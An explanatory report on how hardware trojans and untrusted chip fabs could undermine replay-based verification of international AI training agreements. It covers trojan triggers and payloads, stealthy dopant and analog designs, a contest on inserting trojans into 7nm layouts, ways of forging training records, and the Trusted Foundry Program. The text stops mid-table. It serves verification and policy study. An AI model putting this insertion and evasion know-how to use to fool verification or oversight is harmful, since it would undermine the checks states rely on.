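# Hardware Trojans and Untrusted Chip Fabrication in the Verification of AI Training

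## How training steps are re-executed, and where the chips come from

States that agree to limit AI training will want to check each other's compliance. One proposed check is replay. A developer keeps records of a training run, an inspector picks a few steps, and a computer reruns them to check whether the recorded results follow from the recorded inputs. A match is evidence that the declared run took place.

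To re-execute training steps, an inspector would ideally use the same model of accelerator (a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of AI training, such as a GPU) as the original run. If that accelerator comes from a factory in the inspected state, someone there may have built in a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuitry that a buyer cannot see. The chip might then produce results that match a false training record. The technical literature calls the inspector the verifier and the inspected party, which may be a company or a state, the prover.

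### One training step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps. In each step, the accelerators take a batch of examples from the training data, compute the model's output with the current weights, and measure the error with a loss function. They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An update rule turns the gradient into a small change to each weight, and the next step starts from the new weights with a new batch.

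Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and predicts w × x. In one training example, x = 3 should give 9. The model gives 6, so the squared-error loss is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so the loss falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.01, the update adds 0.18 to w, and the next step starts from w = 2.18.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the general case in two lines:

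$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))$

$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$

Here $W_i$ stands for the weights before step $i$, $X_i$ for the batch, $f$ for the model, $L$ for the loss, $g_i$ for the gradient and $u$ for the update rule. The update rule may use earlier gradients as well as the newest one, as the common Adam optimizer does. A full record of one moment in training must therefore include the optimizer's running averages along with the weights.

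An inspector can check a few training steps by re-executing them, because the starting weights, the batches and their order, the settings and the random seed determine the resulting weights, apart from small rounding differences. Training a new model from scratch is not a reliable check. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end in different and equally valid models, so the inspector cannot expect a match.

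### Replay, from 2021 to 2026

The procedure is based on "proof-of-learning", which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way for a developer to show that it had trained a model it claimed to own. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted it to agreements between states. A state that breaks an agreement is a harder opponent than a model thief, because it has the true training record, which the thief never had, and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original run cost. Shavit assumes a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

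The inspected party keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript, which consists of the settings and random seed, the batches in order, and a checkpoint (a complete copy of the weights) every k steps. It gives the inspector only a cryptographic hash of the transcript. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find a second file that produces the same string. Handing over the hash is therefore a commitment, which fixes the record without revealing it. *SciCheck* uses a single hash for all the checkpoints from one pass through the training data.

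Once it holds the commitment, the inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair the inspected party supplies the earlier checkpoint, the later one and the batches between them, and the replay computer confirms that these fit the hash. It then loads the earlier checkpoint $W_i$, runs the k steps, and arrives at its own version of the later one, $W'_{i+k}$. The comparison is

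$\|W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k}\|_2 < \epsilon$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and ε is the tolerance. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the run itself.

Shavit's plan combined replay with firmware on every accelerator that would log, at random moments, a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check that each logged hash matched a declared transcript. Shavit estimated that it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations, anywhere among ten million chips, within 30 days of its end. This would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

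The replay would happen on a "trusted cluster", an isolated group of chips that both parties trust. Shavit's paper does not settle how two rival states would come to trust the same chips. It recommends open-source designs for the part of a chip that guards the firmware, and leaves a full defence against supply-chain attacks outside its scope.

Later authors kept the idea of replay but had increasing trouble with that cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was more hopeful. It describes one scheme that combines special verification hardware in data centers with a data center that both sides have verified, and says this could work within a few years given serious effort. Scher and Thiergart's employer, the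 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still lists replay on "mutually trusted hardware" as an option in its *Summary*, a 2026 digest of their report.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the same institute, Cankaya takes the opposite view and advises the field to put very little effort into accelerators that two rivals could both trust. Cankaya treats every chip that a party did not make at home as untrusted, even after inspection, and keeps the other parts of the scheme: hash commitments, random challenges and re-execution. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also uses commitments and random challenges without requiring either party to trust the other's hardware. Cankaya's paper is an early draft, published so that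 specialists would find its mistakes, and its worked example is a request to a finished model, not a training step.

Replay also has a weakness that even perfect chips would not fix. A forger might join segments of different runs, or submit "training" code that copies in weights prepared beforehand. Baker and colleagues list countermeasures, such as starting weights and a data order that the inspector can confirm to be random, but they report only limited experiments and do not rule out new attacks.

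### Why an inspector wants the same kind of chip

Computers store most of the numbers in training with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the calculator adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

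An accelerator computes each entry in a matrix by adding thousands of products, with the work spread over many arithmetic units. The order in which it adds the partial sums depends on the chip's design and software, and can change how the result is rounded. *DiFR* (2025), a paper about checking the output of finished models, lists chip architecture, software version and batch size as sources of difference. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same computation can give different numbers even on one chip if the low-level schedule changes. In training, each step builds on the rounded result of the last, so runs with these differences drift apart.

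Much of this variation disappears when the device, software and model are all fixed. *DiFR* cites work in which special routines gave identical results under those conditions, so a checker of model outputs could require an exact match. Training can also be made deterministic. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure built on its own TPU accelerators. On GPUs, fixing the order of additions tends to slow computation.

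Exact replay is much harder across different kinds of accelerator, and the tolerance ε has to be wide enough for honest runs to pass, which also leaves room for forgery. According to *OVIG* (2026), attacks can exploit wide tolerances, especially when the replayed stretch is long. The paper proposes comparing gradients and allowing for the drift expected between honest runs on different chips. Emulating the original chip in software is impractical at scale, since one expert told Baker and colleagues that the overhead is roughly 10,000-fold.

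Suppose a US inspector is checking a training run done on Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips. The inspector could replay the steps on Nvidia chips, but the inspected party would have to convert its code, and the order of additions would change. The two results would differ, and the inspector wouldn't know whether rounding explained the whole difference. Replaying the steps on Ascend chips could allow a much closer comparison, but Huawei designs those chips in China, and a Chinese foundry, SMIC, manufactures them. (A foundry makes chips from other firms' designs; its plant is called a fab.) Baker and colleagues note that an inspector may well want to run tests on the same kind of chip the inspected party uses, and that a hardware backdoor could compromise those tests.

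In the reverse case, a Chinese inspector checks a run on Nvidia accelerators, which Nvidia designs in the United States and the foundry TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan. The inspected state has jurisdiction over the designer but not over most of the fabs. This gives the inspector little reassurance, because the inspector controls neither the designer nor the fabs.

### From specification to delivery

Neither inspector can judge such a chip without knowing whose hands it passed through. The usual division of labour looks like this.

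| Stage | What it produces | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | A description of what the chip must do, at what speed and power | The design company |
| Logic design | Code that describes the circuit's behaviour, then a network of logic gates | The design company, with outside suppliers of design software and ready-made blocks |
| Layout | The layout file, a geometric description of every layer (usually in GDSII format) | The design company or a contractor, often with standard cells (ready-made small circuits, such as a logic gate) from the foundry |
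| Masks | Patterned plates, which project each layer onto silicon | The foundry or a specialist mask maker |
| Fabrication | Wafers, each holding many copies of the chip | The foundry |
| Packaging | Single chips, cut from the wafer and mounted, in accelerators usually beside stacks of memory | The foundry or a packaging contractor |
| Test | Working chips, sorted from faulty ones | The foundry or a contractor, with test programs from the designer |
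| Delivery | Boards and servers at the customer's site | Server makers, distributors and shippers |

The main change in who can check the chip comes when the design company sends the layout file to the foundry. Until then the chip is data, and the company can compare one version with the next. The foundry then has both the file and the machines, and the company gets back chips whose features are far too small to see with ordinary light. An inspector who buys finished accelerators comes in at the last stage and has normally seen none of the files.

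A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing mask normally leaves a paper trail, requires several layers of approval, and is noticed by many people in the company. These internal controls protect a foundry against a rogue employee, but offer less protection against a government that orders the change with management's support. Even then, each additional approval involves another person who might reveal the change.

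Shavit's proposed supply-chain monitoring would not detect altered circuitry either, because it would show only how many chips exist and who has them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range that efficient training chips need. Shavit proposed monitoring those plants and tracking every wafer through cutting and packaging to the chip's final owner.

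### Correct results and secret data

The inspector needs the replay machine to produce correct results. An incorrect result may be a false pass, in which replay confirms a false declaration, or a false alarm, in which replay contradicts a true one. A false alarm also harms an honest inspected party. The inspected party needs the machine to keep its weights and training data secret. The machine must hold the real weights and data to repeat a real training step, and a developer or a state will not hand those to a rival.

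The inspected state has to worry that a chip supplied by the inspector will leak information, while the inspector has to worry that one supplied by the inspected state will deliberately miscalculate. In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspected party guards the room from outside by controlling all communication, shielding against radio emissions and checking people as they leave. A chip built to leak then has very few ways to get anything out. These measures do not stop a chip from reporting a false "match", because that result leaves the room through the permitted channel. To ensure correct results, Baker and colleagues have the inspector supply, secure and operate the chips, which is straightforward only as long as the inspector does not need the other side's accelerators.

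There are three ways to address this problem. The inspector can use only chips from fabs it controls and accept the rounding mismatch. The two sides can test chips electrically, image their circuitry or jointly supervise their manufacture until both accept them. Or each side can run the computation on its own hardware and compare results with the other, so that no chip has to be trusted by both.

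## What a hardware trojan is and how it gets into a chip

A hardware trojan usually has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. Until the trigger occurs, the chip behaves as its buyer expects, so it can pass ordinary tests. An attacker can insert a trojan at any stage of the supply chain, according to *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for a German federal agency.

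### Triggers and payloads

Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number arriving at a certain part of the chip. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 such numbers, so a tester trying a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all, while an attacker who knows the number needs only one attempt. A trigger can also be a sequence of inputs, a count of clock cycles, a temperature reading or a radio signal. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active, so their payload has to be slight enough to escape notice.

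*ICAS*, a paper by Trippel, Shin and colleagues on measuring how exposed a chip layout is to tampering, describes the ideal trigger as small, stealthy and controllable. Such a trigger needs little or no extra circuitry, depends on events so rare that tests and normal use do not set it off, and lets the attacker set it off at will. These aims conflict because a digital circuit that recognises a rare series of events usually needs many gates, and more gates leave a larger trace in the chip's power consumption.

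The payload may leak data, change a value inside the chip, slow the chip down, wear it out early or stop it. In a replay, the inspector worries mainly about a payload that changes a result, because it could produce a false pass.

An attacker needs to know more about a chip to cause a more precise effect. Sisejkovic and colleagues give the example of a gate attached to a random wire, which inverts the wire's signal when activated. Anyone with access to the design could add it without understanding the chip, but they could not predict the damage, and the trojan might never activate. Stopping a processor when it receives a certain sequence of instructions is harder, because the attacker must first find the part of the circuit that reads instructions. A false pass requires similar precision, because the accelerator has to return a particular wrong result at a particular moment. The attacker must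 therefore understand the accelerator well or have help from someone who does.

### Bugs, defects, firmware and counterfeits

A hardware trojan is a deliberate change to a chip. Sisejkovic and colleagues count an unintended change as a random fault. A design bug is a mistake in the design files, so every copy of the chip has it. A manufacturing defect, such as a broken wire, normally affects only some copies. Factories test for defects by checking that the intended functions work, which does little to reveal an extra function.

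Malicious firmware is software stored on the device. It can do as much harm as a hardware trojan, but the owner can in principle read and replace it, whereas no update can remove a circuit from silicon. An attacker may combine the two, using a small change in the circuitry to give a malicious program privileges it should not have.

A counterfeit chip is a forgery or a misdescribed part. *Hardware Security*, by Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, counts chips that failed factory tests, chips with false labels, and used chips from old equipment repackaged as new as counterfeits. The usual motive is money, and the chip may contain no malicious circuitry. Counterfeits still matter to an inspector because a supply chain that lets them in could also let in one with a trojan.

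Intent is hard to infer from a circuit. Manufacturers build in test ports so that engineers can examine a chip's internal state, then disable or lock those ports before sale. If one remains usable, an outsider can't easily tell whether the manufacturer left it that way by mistake, for repairs or to spy on customers.

### Who can insert a trojan

Someone who attacks early in the process works with readable design code but has less control over the physical chip than someone who attacks late. The five main routes are as follows.

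| Attacker | What they can see | What they can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier of a bought-in design block | Its own block, and whatever the customer reveals about the rest | That block only |
| Maker of the design software | The whole design, as the software processes it | Anything the software writes, but it must make the change automatically |
| Insider at the design company | Readable design code and the purpose of the chip | Whatever their access allows, with colleagues nearby who may notice |
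| Someone who intercepts the layout file | The finished geometry, without the code behind it | The file, if the altered version passes the foundry's checks |
| Foundry | The layout, the standard cells and the details of the manufacturing process | Any physical feature of the chip |

Design blocks bought from other companies are hard to check because the customer has no clean copy to compare them with. A trojan added by an insider is also hard to find because, as Rostami and colleagues point out, the team that checks the design may not know what to look for. Changes made to the layout file in transit are easier to detect. The design company can hash the file before sending it and compare the result with a hash of the file that arrives. This would not reveal changes that the foundry makes afterwards.

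The foundry receives only shapes, but it can work backwards from the layout to the transistors and then to the logic gates. According to Sisejkovic and colleagues, existing tools automate only part of this work, and people have to do the rest. The foundry also has limited time and space. Trippel and colleagues note that fabrication usually has to be finished within about three months, and that the designer would readily notice a larger chip.

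Packaging companies and shippers can't redesign a finished circuit, but they could add a component inside the package or swap the whole chip for another.

Sisejkovic and colleagues turn these differences into rough scores for the effort $E$ of inserting a targeted trojan and its likely impact $I$:

$E = \kappa / \tau, \qquad I = \tau \times \delta$

Here κ is the difficulty of understanding the design, from 1 for readable code to 5 for a finished device. The
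value τ is 1 if the design's owner trusts the environment and 2 if not, and δ is 2 if the attacker has direct access to the whole design and 1 if not. A foundry employee who alters the layout has κ = 3, τ = 2 and δ = 2, which gives an effort of 1.5 and an impact of 4. An outside contractor who receives the design code has an effort of 0.5 and an impact of 4, and an insider at the design company has an effort of 1 and an impact of 2. The inputs are judgments, so the scores give only a plausible ranking. On this ranking, outside design contractors and foundries pose the greatest threat.

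Most research on foundry attacks assumes an honest designer. Trippel and colleagues, for instance, assume that trusted parties design the chip, lay it out and test it afterwards, and that only the foundry is hostile. This roughly fits a US company that sends its own design abroad, but not a US inspector who buys Huawei's Ascend accelerators, because the inspected state has authority over both the designer and the foundry. The state could give the foundry the original design code, so the foundry wouldn't have to reverse engineer it. It could also have the trojan put into the design itself. The layout file would then contain the trojan, so comparing the file with the finished chip would reveal no difference.

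Sisejkovic and colleagues think such cooperation may be more likely than an attack by one person acting alone. In their example, an employee reveals that a processor will go into an aircraft, a design contractor adds a trojan that a radio signal can activate, a packaging company fits the antenna, and an employee of the aircraft maker installs the chip.

### Four kinds of change

The attacker can **add logic** to the chip by inserting extra gates and wires. This is the most flexible method because extra gates can in principle perform any function. The attacker needs free space for the gates, a route from the payload to a wire that matters, and connections between the trigger and the payload. Free space is common. According to Trippel and colleagues, components occupy only 60–70% of the available sites in a typical layout because the designer needs room for wiring.

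An attacker can swap one standard cell, such as a logic gate, for another. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 when either is, so replacing one with the other changes the output for two of the four possible inputs. The swap may need no extra space, and some cells look alike under a microscope. However, a wrong gate in a busy part of the chip causes constant errors that ordinary tests catch, so the attacker has to find a place where the difference rarely matters. Trippel and colleagues knew of no trojan made by substituting or removing components that had been shown to be both stealthy and controllable.

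**Altered doping.** Doping adds small amounts of other elements to silicon, which determines how a transistor conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that a foundry could change the doping of existing transistors so that a gate always gives the same output, without changing the gate's wiring or visible outline.

Becker and colleagues tried the idea on a random number generator, the circuit a computer uses to make encryption keys. In the 2014 extended version of their paper, they describe the target as a digital circuit derived from the generator design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It should produce numbers with 128 bits of security, so an eavesdropper would have about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities to try. The trojan fixed many of the generator's internal bits at constant values and left only 32 that varied unpredictably. An attacker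 who knew the constants would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, few enough for an ordinary computer.

The output still looked random because the circuit encrypts its internal values before releasing them, and it passed a standard set of randomness tests from the US standards agency NIST. The altered circuit also passed the generator's built-in self-test, which runs a fixed input through the circuit and compares a checksum of the output with a stored value. Its output was different but had the same checksum. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues changed the power consumption of just two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still computed every result correctly, but someone who measured its power consumption in the right way could recover the secret key.

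Becker and colleagues expected the hard part in practice to be understanding the design and the test procedure. They also claimed that the trojan would resist even detailed optical inspection. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal the doping changes. They removed the upper layers of a test chip that used the same doping principle to hide its function. Under the electron beam, the electrical contacts appeared brighter or darker depending on the doping beneath them, and the team could distinguish all four possible combinations.

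This shows that doping trojans can be detected, although finding one is laborious. The examiner has to strip the chip down to the contact layer, which destroys it, and may need up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of metal wiring. Sugawara and colleagues also worked on a dedicated test chip and did not have to search a large commercial processor for a few altered gates.

**Analog triggers.** An ordinary digital trigger that counts events needs hundreds of gates. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) replaces them with a few transistors and a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switches between 0 and 1, the capacitor takes a little charge from it. This charge gradually leaks away, so occasional switching has no lasting effect. Rapid, repeated switching adds charge faster than it leaks, and the payload activates once enough has built up.

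In Yang and colleagues' example, the payload changes the stored bit that a processor uses to determine whether a program has special privileges. An attacker could run an ordinary program that makes the chosen wire switch very often, and the program would then gain control of the machine. Communications of the ACM reported that the researchers built the backdoor into an actual chip.

A2 is hard to catch because, unlike earlier designs, it is both small and triggered only by an unusual pattern of activity. Measurements of power and timing work best against large trojans, and tests with many different inputs work best against trojans that are easy to activate. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes a detector on the chip itself, but if the suspect foundry also manufactures the detector, it may be able to tamper with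 that too.

### A contest on 7-nanometre layouts

A2 shows that a trojan can be tiny. A contest in 2022 and 2023 tested a separate question, whether an attacker can fit added logic into a crowded modern layout when designers are trying to prevent it. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. Fourteen defending teams registered and four reached the final. The four finalist teams had 23 designers, who spent an estimated 3,240 hours on the work, while three attackers spent about 1,080 hours.

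The organisers supplied layouts of six encryption circuits. The defenders tried to leave as little usable space as possible, for example by shrinking the layout, adding working components or moving existing ones to break up the gaps. Their versions had to do the same job as the originals, meet the timing requirements and obey every design rule, meaning the limits on shape and spacing that a layout must respect for a foundry to manufacture it. The defenders could not plug the gaps with spare or filler cells, because an attacker can remove those without affecting the circuit's function.

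The attackers had the layouts, the standard cells, the timing limits and a list of the registers that held sensitive data. They prepared 36 trojans, six for each circuit, designed to leak data, cause errors or waste power. Each increased the number of cells by less than 0.5%. The attackers inserted them with a standard industry procedure for small, late corrections to a layout, and each attempt took only tens of minutes. During the contest, insertion had to be fully automated, and the attackers could not repair violations by hand or improve their method beyond fixing bugs.

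The defences made insertion much harder, but no team kept every trojan out. In the attackers' most aggressive mode, which let the software rearrange existing components, every trojan fitted into every layout, though the result usually violated design rules or timing limits. In one circuit, the winning team had removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent free sites. The two less aggressive modes failed there, but the most aggressive one still inserted a trojan that leaked data, without violating any design rules.

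After the contest, the attackers improved their software and tried again on the final layouts from the best three teams. The 36 trojans and three teams made 108 combinations.

| Best result for each combination | Contest software | Improved software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No violations | 1 of 108 | 18 of 108 |
| Some design-rule violations | 96 of 108 | 90 of 108 |
| Estimated share free of violations after manual repair | About 45% | About 84% |

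The 84% figure includes cases that a person would have to repair by hand. Only 18 of the 108 cases (17%) succeeded automatically. The other 90 had design-rule violations, and Knechtel and colleagues estimated from trial repairs that an attacker could fix about 81% of them, or about 73, which brings the total to about 91. The repairs took a few minutes on average.

The contest is good evidence that trojans can be inserted even into a full layout, contrary to what some earlier papers had claimed. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a real fab. The 7-nanometre technology was an academic imitation of a commercial one, and nobody manufactured the altered chips. The attackers did not have to work out from the layout which registers were sensitive, because the organisers told them. The trojans also did not have to survive testing after manufacture, which Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge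 might have exposed them.

Some of the rules made the attackers' job harder than it would be in practice. Real layouts usually contain filler cells, and a foundry could remove some to make room for a trojan. The effect of scale is harder to judge. The largest of the six circuits had about 264,000 cells, while a modern AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors. The accelerator has more places to hide a trojan, but the attacker also has far more circuitry to understand before choosing a place.

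### Alleged cases outside the laboratory

Researchers have built trojans into working chips, but there is little public evidence of anyone using one against a real customer. Becker and colleagues said in 2013 that nobody had yet found a real case, and Sisejkovic and colleagues still knew of no confirmed one in January 2023. In a December 2024 paper, Knechtel and colleagues argued that trojans matter in practice, but they cited researchers' own test chips and discussions of "potential" weaknesses in military chips, not a confirmed trojan inserted by a foundry.

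The lack of cases does not show that trojans are absent, because they are hard to find. Sisejkovic and colleagues also suggest that a company that found one might keep quiet to protect its business. They mention a well-known rumour that trojans disabled a Syrian radar system before an airstrike, but describe it as speculation.

The best-documented dispute concerns the ProASIC3, a chip from the US company Microsemi whose circuitry customers configure after buying it. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, presented in September 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods claimed the first real-world detection of a backdoor in a military-grade chip of this type. They reported finding it among extra functions of the chip's test port, in the silicon and not in firmware, where a secret key unlocked it. They said they had extracted the key in one day, and that it was the same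 in every ProASIC3 and in three related product families.

An early draft had become public by accident in May. Blogs quickly claimed that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor, as Skorobogatov recounts in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. Microsemi replied that customers could choose a security setting that blocked all passcode access, including access to the "internal test facility". Schneier (2012), a security writer, reproduced parts of the exchange in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*. The company also said it checked that the facility was off in shipped chips, which led SecurityWeek to ask what kind of device the researchers had tested.

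Microsemi's reply makes a foundry trojan an unlikely explanation. The company knew about the test feature and had a setting to disable it, so the designer probably added it. The two sides disagreed about whether an outsider could use it in chips sold to customers. A usable test port with a shared key is a serious weakness even if nobody intended it as a backdoor.

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add a tiny chip to server boards from the US company Supermicro. According to the story, the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. Supermicro later said that an outside firm had tested samples of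 its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, but has not produced an affected board for others to examine. Even if the story is true, it mainly concerns an extra part on a circuit board, which is easier to find than a few altered gates inside a chip.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export controls. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely, but it gave no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer argued that a hidden kill switch would create a weakness that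 hackers and hostile states could exploit.

The Chinese complaint was about features that Nvidia, the designer, might have added, perhaps at the US government's request. It did not concern the foundry, TSMC. Nvidia reasonably argued that a backdoor would hurt its business and its customers, but the regulator could not use that argument to check the chip. Huawei would face the same difficulty if a US inspector asked it to prove that an Ascend accelerator contained no trojan.

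## The first answer: use only chips from fabs one controls

An inspector who controls every step of a chip's production does not have to search the finished chip for a trojan. The US Department of Defense has taken this approach to its most sensitive custom chips since 2004 through its Trusted Foundry Program. The program's history is the best public evidence of what relying on where a chip was made costs and where that approach fails.

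### The case for trust by origin

Searching a finished chip for a trojan is extremely hard. At a 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics*, a congresswoman suggested that a hidden kill switch might need only 1,000 transistors. Brett Hamilton, an engineer who checked chips for the US Navy, replied that the largest commercial chip at the time had 20 billion. The switch would make up one in 20 million of that chip's transistors. Hamilton added that the Defense Department used hundreds of thousands of microelectronic parts and could not solve the problem by testing.

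Someone inspecting a chip for trojans also has to know what to look for. The usual tests of the time missed both Becker's doping trojan and the A2 analog trigger, and an attacker may have a method that nobody has published.

Vetting avoids both difficulties. If the designer, mask maker, foundry, packaging plant and shipper employ only people cleared by the inspector's government, and nobody else can touch the files or the wafers, an attacker has to recruit an insider, however clever the trojan is. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, states this view most strongly: "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication". According to the board, neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering can reliably find a malicious change.

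The argument holds only if vetted parties handle every step. Cohen (2007), in *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*, told Congress that it made little sense to go to great lengths to get a trusted chip and then ship it to a foreign company for packaging. Cohen worked on the program at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon.

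Insiders remain a risk even in a fab one controls. Bloom, Narahari and Simha, in *Fab Forensics*, point out that a single rogue employee could tamper with the layout file. They propose putting a security chip in every workstation that edits the file. The security chip signs a log of each change, the fab sends the log to the designer, and the masks print a hash of the log onto the finished chips. The scheme assumes that the fab's owner is honest and that the employee can replace software but not open the computer and alter its hardware. It would therefore strengthen a fab that the inspector already controls, but would not protect against a hostile one.

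The Defense Science Board accepted that some risk would remain. It thought that avoiding risk altogether, if that were possible, would cost too much.

### The IBM contract

The US government first tried owning a fab. According to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, opened its own chip plant in 1990 and had National Semiconductor run it. The plant fell behind as commercial technology advanced. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Trusted Foundry* (2006), a budget document, put the initial cost of upgrading it at $1.7 billion, which was more than the NSA could afford.

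By Cohen's figures, a military fab could not earn enough revenue to sustain itself. His rule of thumb is that a fab needs annual revenue of three times its capital cost, so a $5 billion plant needs $15 billion a year. The Pentagon and its suppliers bought about $1 billion of military and aerospace chips a year, and perhaps another $2–4 billion of ordinary commercial ones. Even if all of these orders had gone to the new plant, they would have covered at most a third of the revenue it needed.

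Commercial fabs were meanwhile moving abroad. In June 2003 a statement in the Congressional Record (2003) warned that the United States would lose the ability to obtain advanced chips from trusted sources if manufacturing kept shifting to East Asia. As a customer, the Pentagon had little power to stop this, because the military share of the chip market had fallen from 7% in the 1970s to 1 or 2%. On 10 October 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, ordered a strategy for trusted chips. Under guidance issued in January 2004, programs with the highest security needs were to have their custom chips made through a "trusted foundry service".

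IBM provided that service. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told Congress that IBM was the only US company that could meet the need at the leading edge. Mak was testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending. The NSA negotiated a "take-or-pay" contract with IBM, under which the government pays for an agreed amount of production even if it doesn't use it all. The contract had ten one-year options, running to fiscal year 2013. In return, IBM upgraded its facilities and tightened their security.

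The Pentagon's share of the cost was $22.4 million in fiscal 2005 and $31.2 million in 2006, and the NSA contributed similar amounts. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's budget document *Trusted Foundry* (2010) lists $50.8 million for 2010, including $10 million that Congress had added, and about $36 million a year planned until 2015. These sums are a small fraction of the price of a fab.

A new office at the NSA, the Trusted Access Program Office, kept costs down by pooling orders. Making a set of masks is expensive, so the office put several customers' designs on the same wafer. In fiscal 2006 it arranged 13 such wafers, with an average of 15 designs on each. It estimated that customers had saved more than $160 million compared with buying separately.

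### What accreditation covers

From 2006 the government extended the scheme to other companies, most of which had older technology. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Getting Started* repeats the official definition of trust as confidence that comes from assessing the people and processes behind a chip. Assessors therefore check that the supplier's site and staff have security clearances, but they do not have to examine each chip.

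A supplier can be accredited for design, mask making, fabrication, packaging, testing or brokerage. Six companies had accreditation in March 2007, and 64 had it by August 2014. Only 15 of the suppliers other than IBM could fabricate chips, and industry officials told the GAO that customers made little use of these 15 because they lacked the technology customers wanted. Cohen thought that a US supplier could get the clearances at reasonable cost but that large foreign companies could not readily do so.

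The rule has always applied mainly to custom chips. The Pentagon buys most of its chips from catalogues, and Cohen expected that to continue. He argued that mass-produced chips would be harder to target, because millions of civilians use the same part, and that the Pentagon could protect itself by buying anonymously. Anonymous buying protects against an attacker who tampers with one customer's order, but not against a designer or foundry that puts the same trojan in every copy and activates it later. AI accelerators are catalogue products, so accreditation does not protect an inspector who buys them on the open market.

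### The sale to GlobalFoundries

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a U.S.-based company with an owner in Abu Dhabi. The sale closed in July 2015 and left the Pentagon dependent on a foreign-owned company for its most advanced trusted chips. Mak found no near-term alternative. She said the department's strategy had dealt with malicious changes and leaks of secret designs, but not with the risk of relying on one supplier. Andre Gudger, a Pentagon official, told the House Armed Services Committee that losing access to the foundry would cost the department more than $1 billion.

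GlobalFoundries agreed to run the former IBM plants through a US subsidiary, which kept the trusted line open. The government's access became uncertain again in August 2018, when the company stopped developing its next generation of chips, at 7 nanometres. The Potomac Institute's *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) considered what the government could do if it lost access: put the contract out to tender again, build its own foundry, buy the GlobalFoundries plants, or split production between two factories.

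The government awarded GlobalFoundries a third contract in 2023 with a ceiling above $3 billion, according to Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024). IBM also received a ten-year contract to set up a secure production flow in factories that include the ones it had sold.

The trusted line stayed fairly close to the leading edge at first, then fell behind. Process names such as "45 nanometres" no longer describe any one dimension of a transistor, but a smaller number still means a newer and denser process. The figures for 2017 come from *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper by a working group of NDIA, the US defence industry's trade association.

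| Date | Best trusted process | Commercial leading edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
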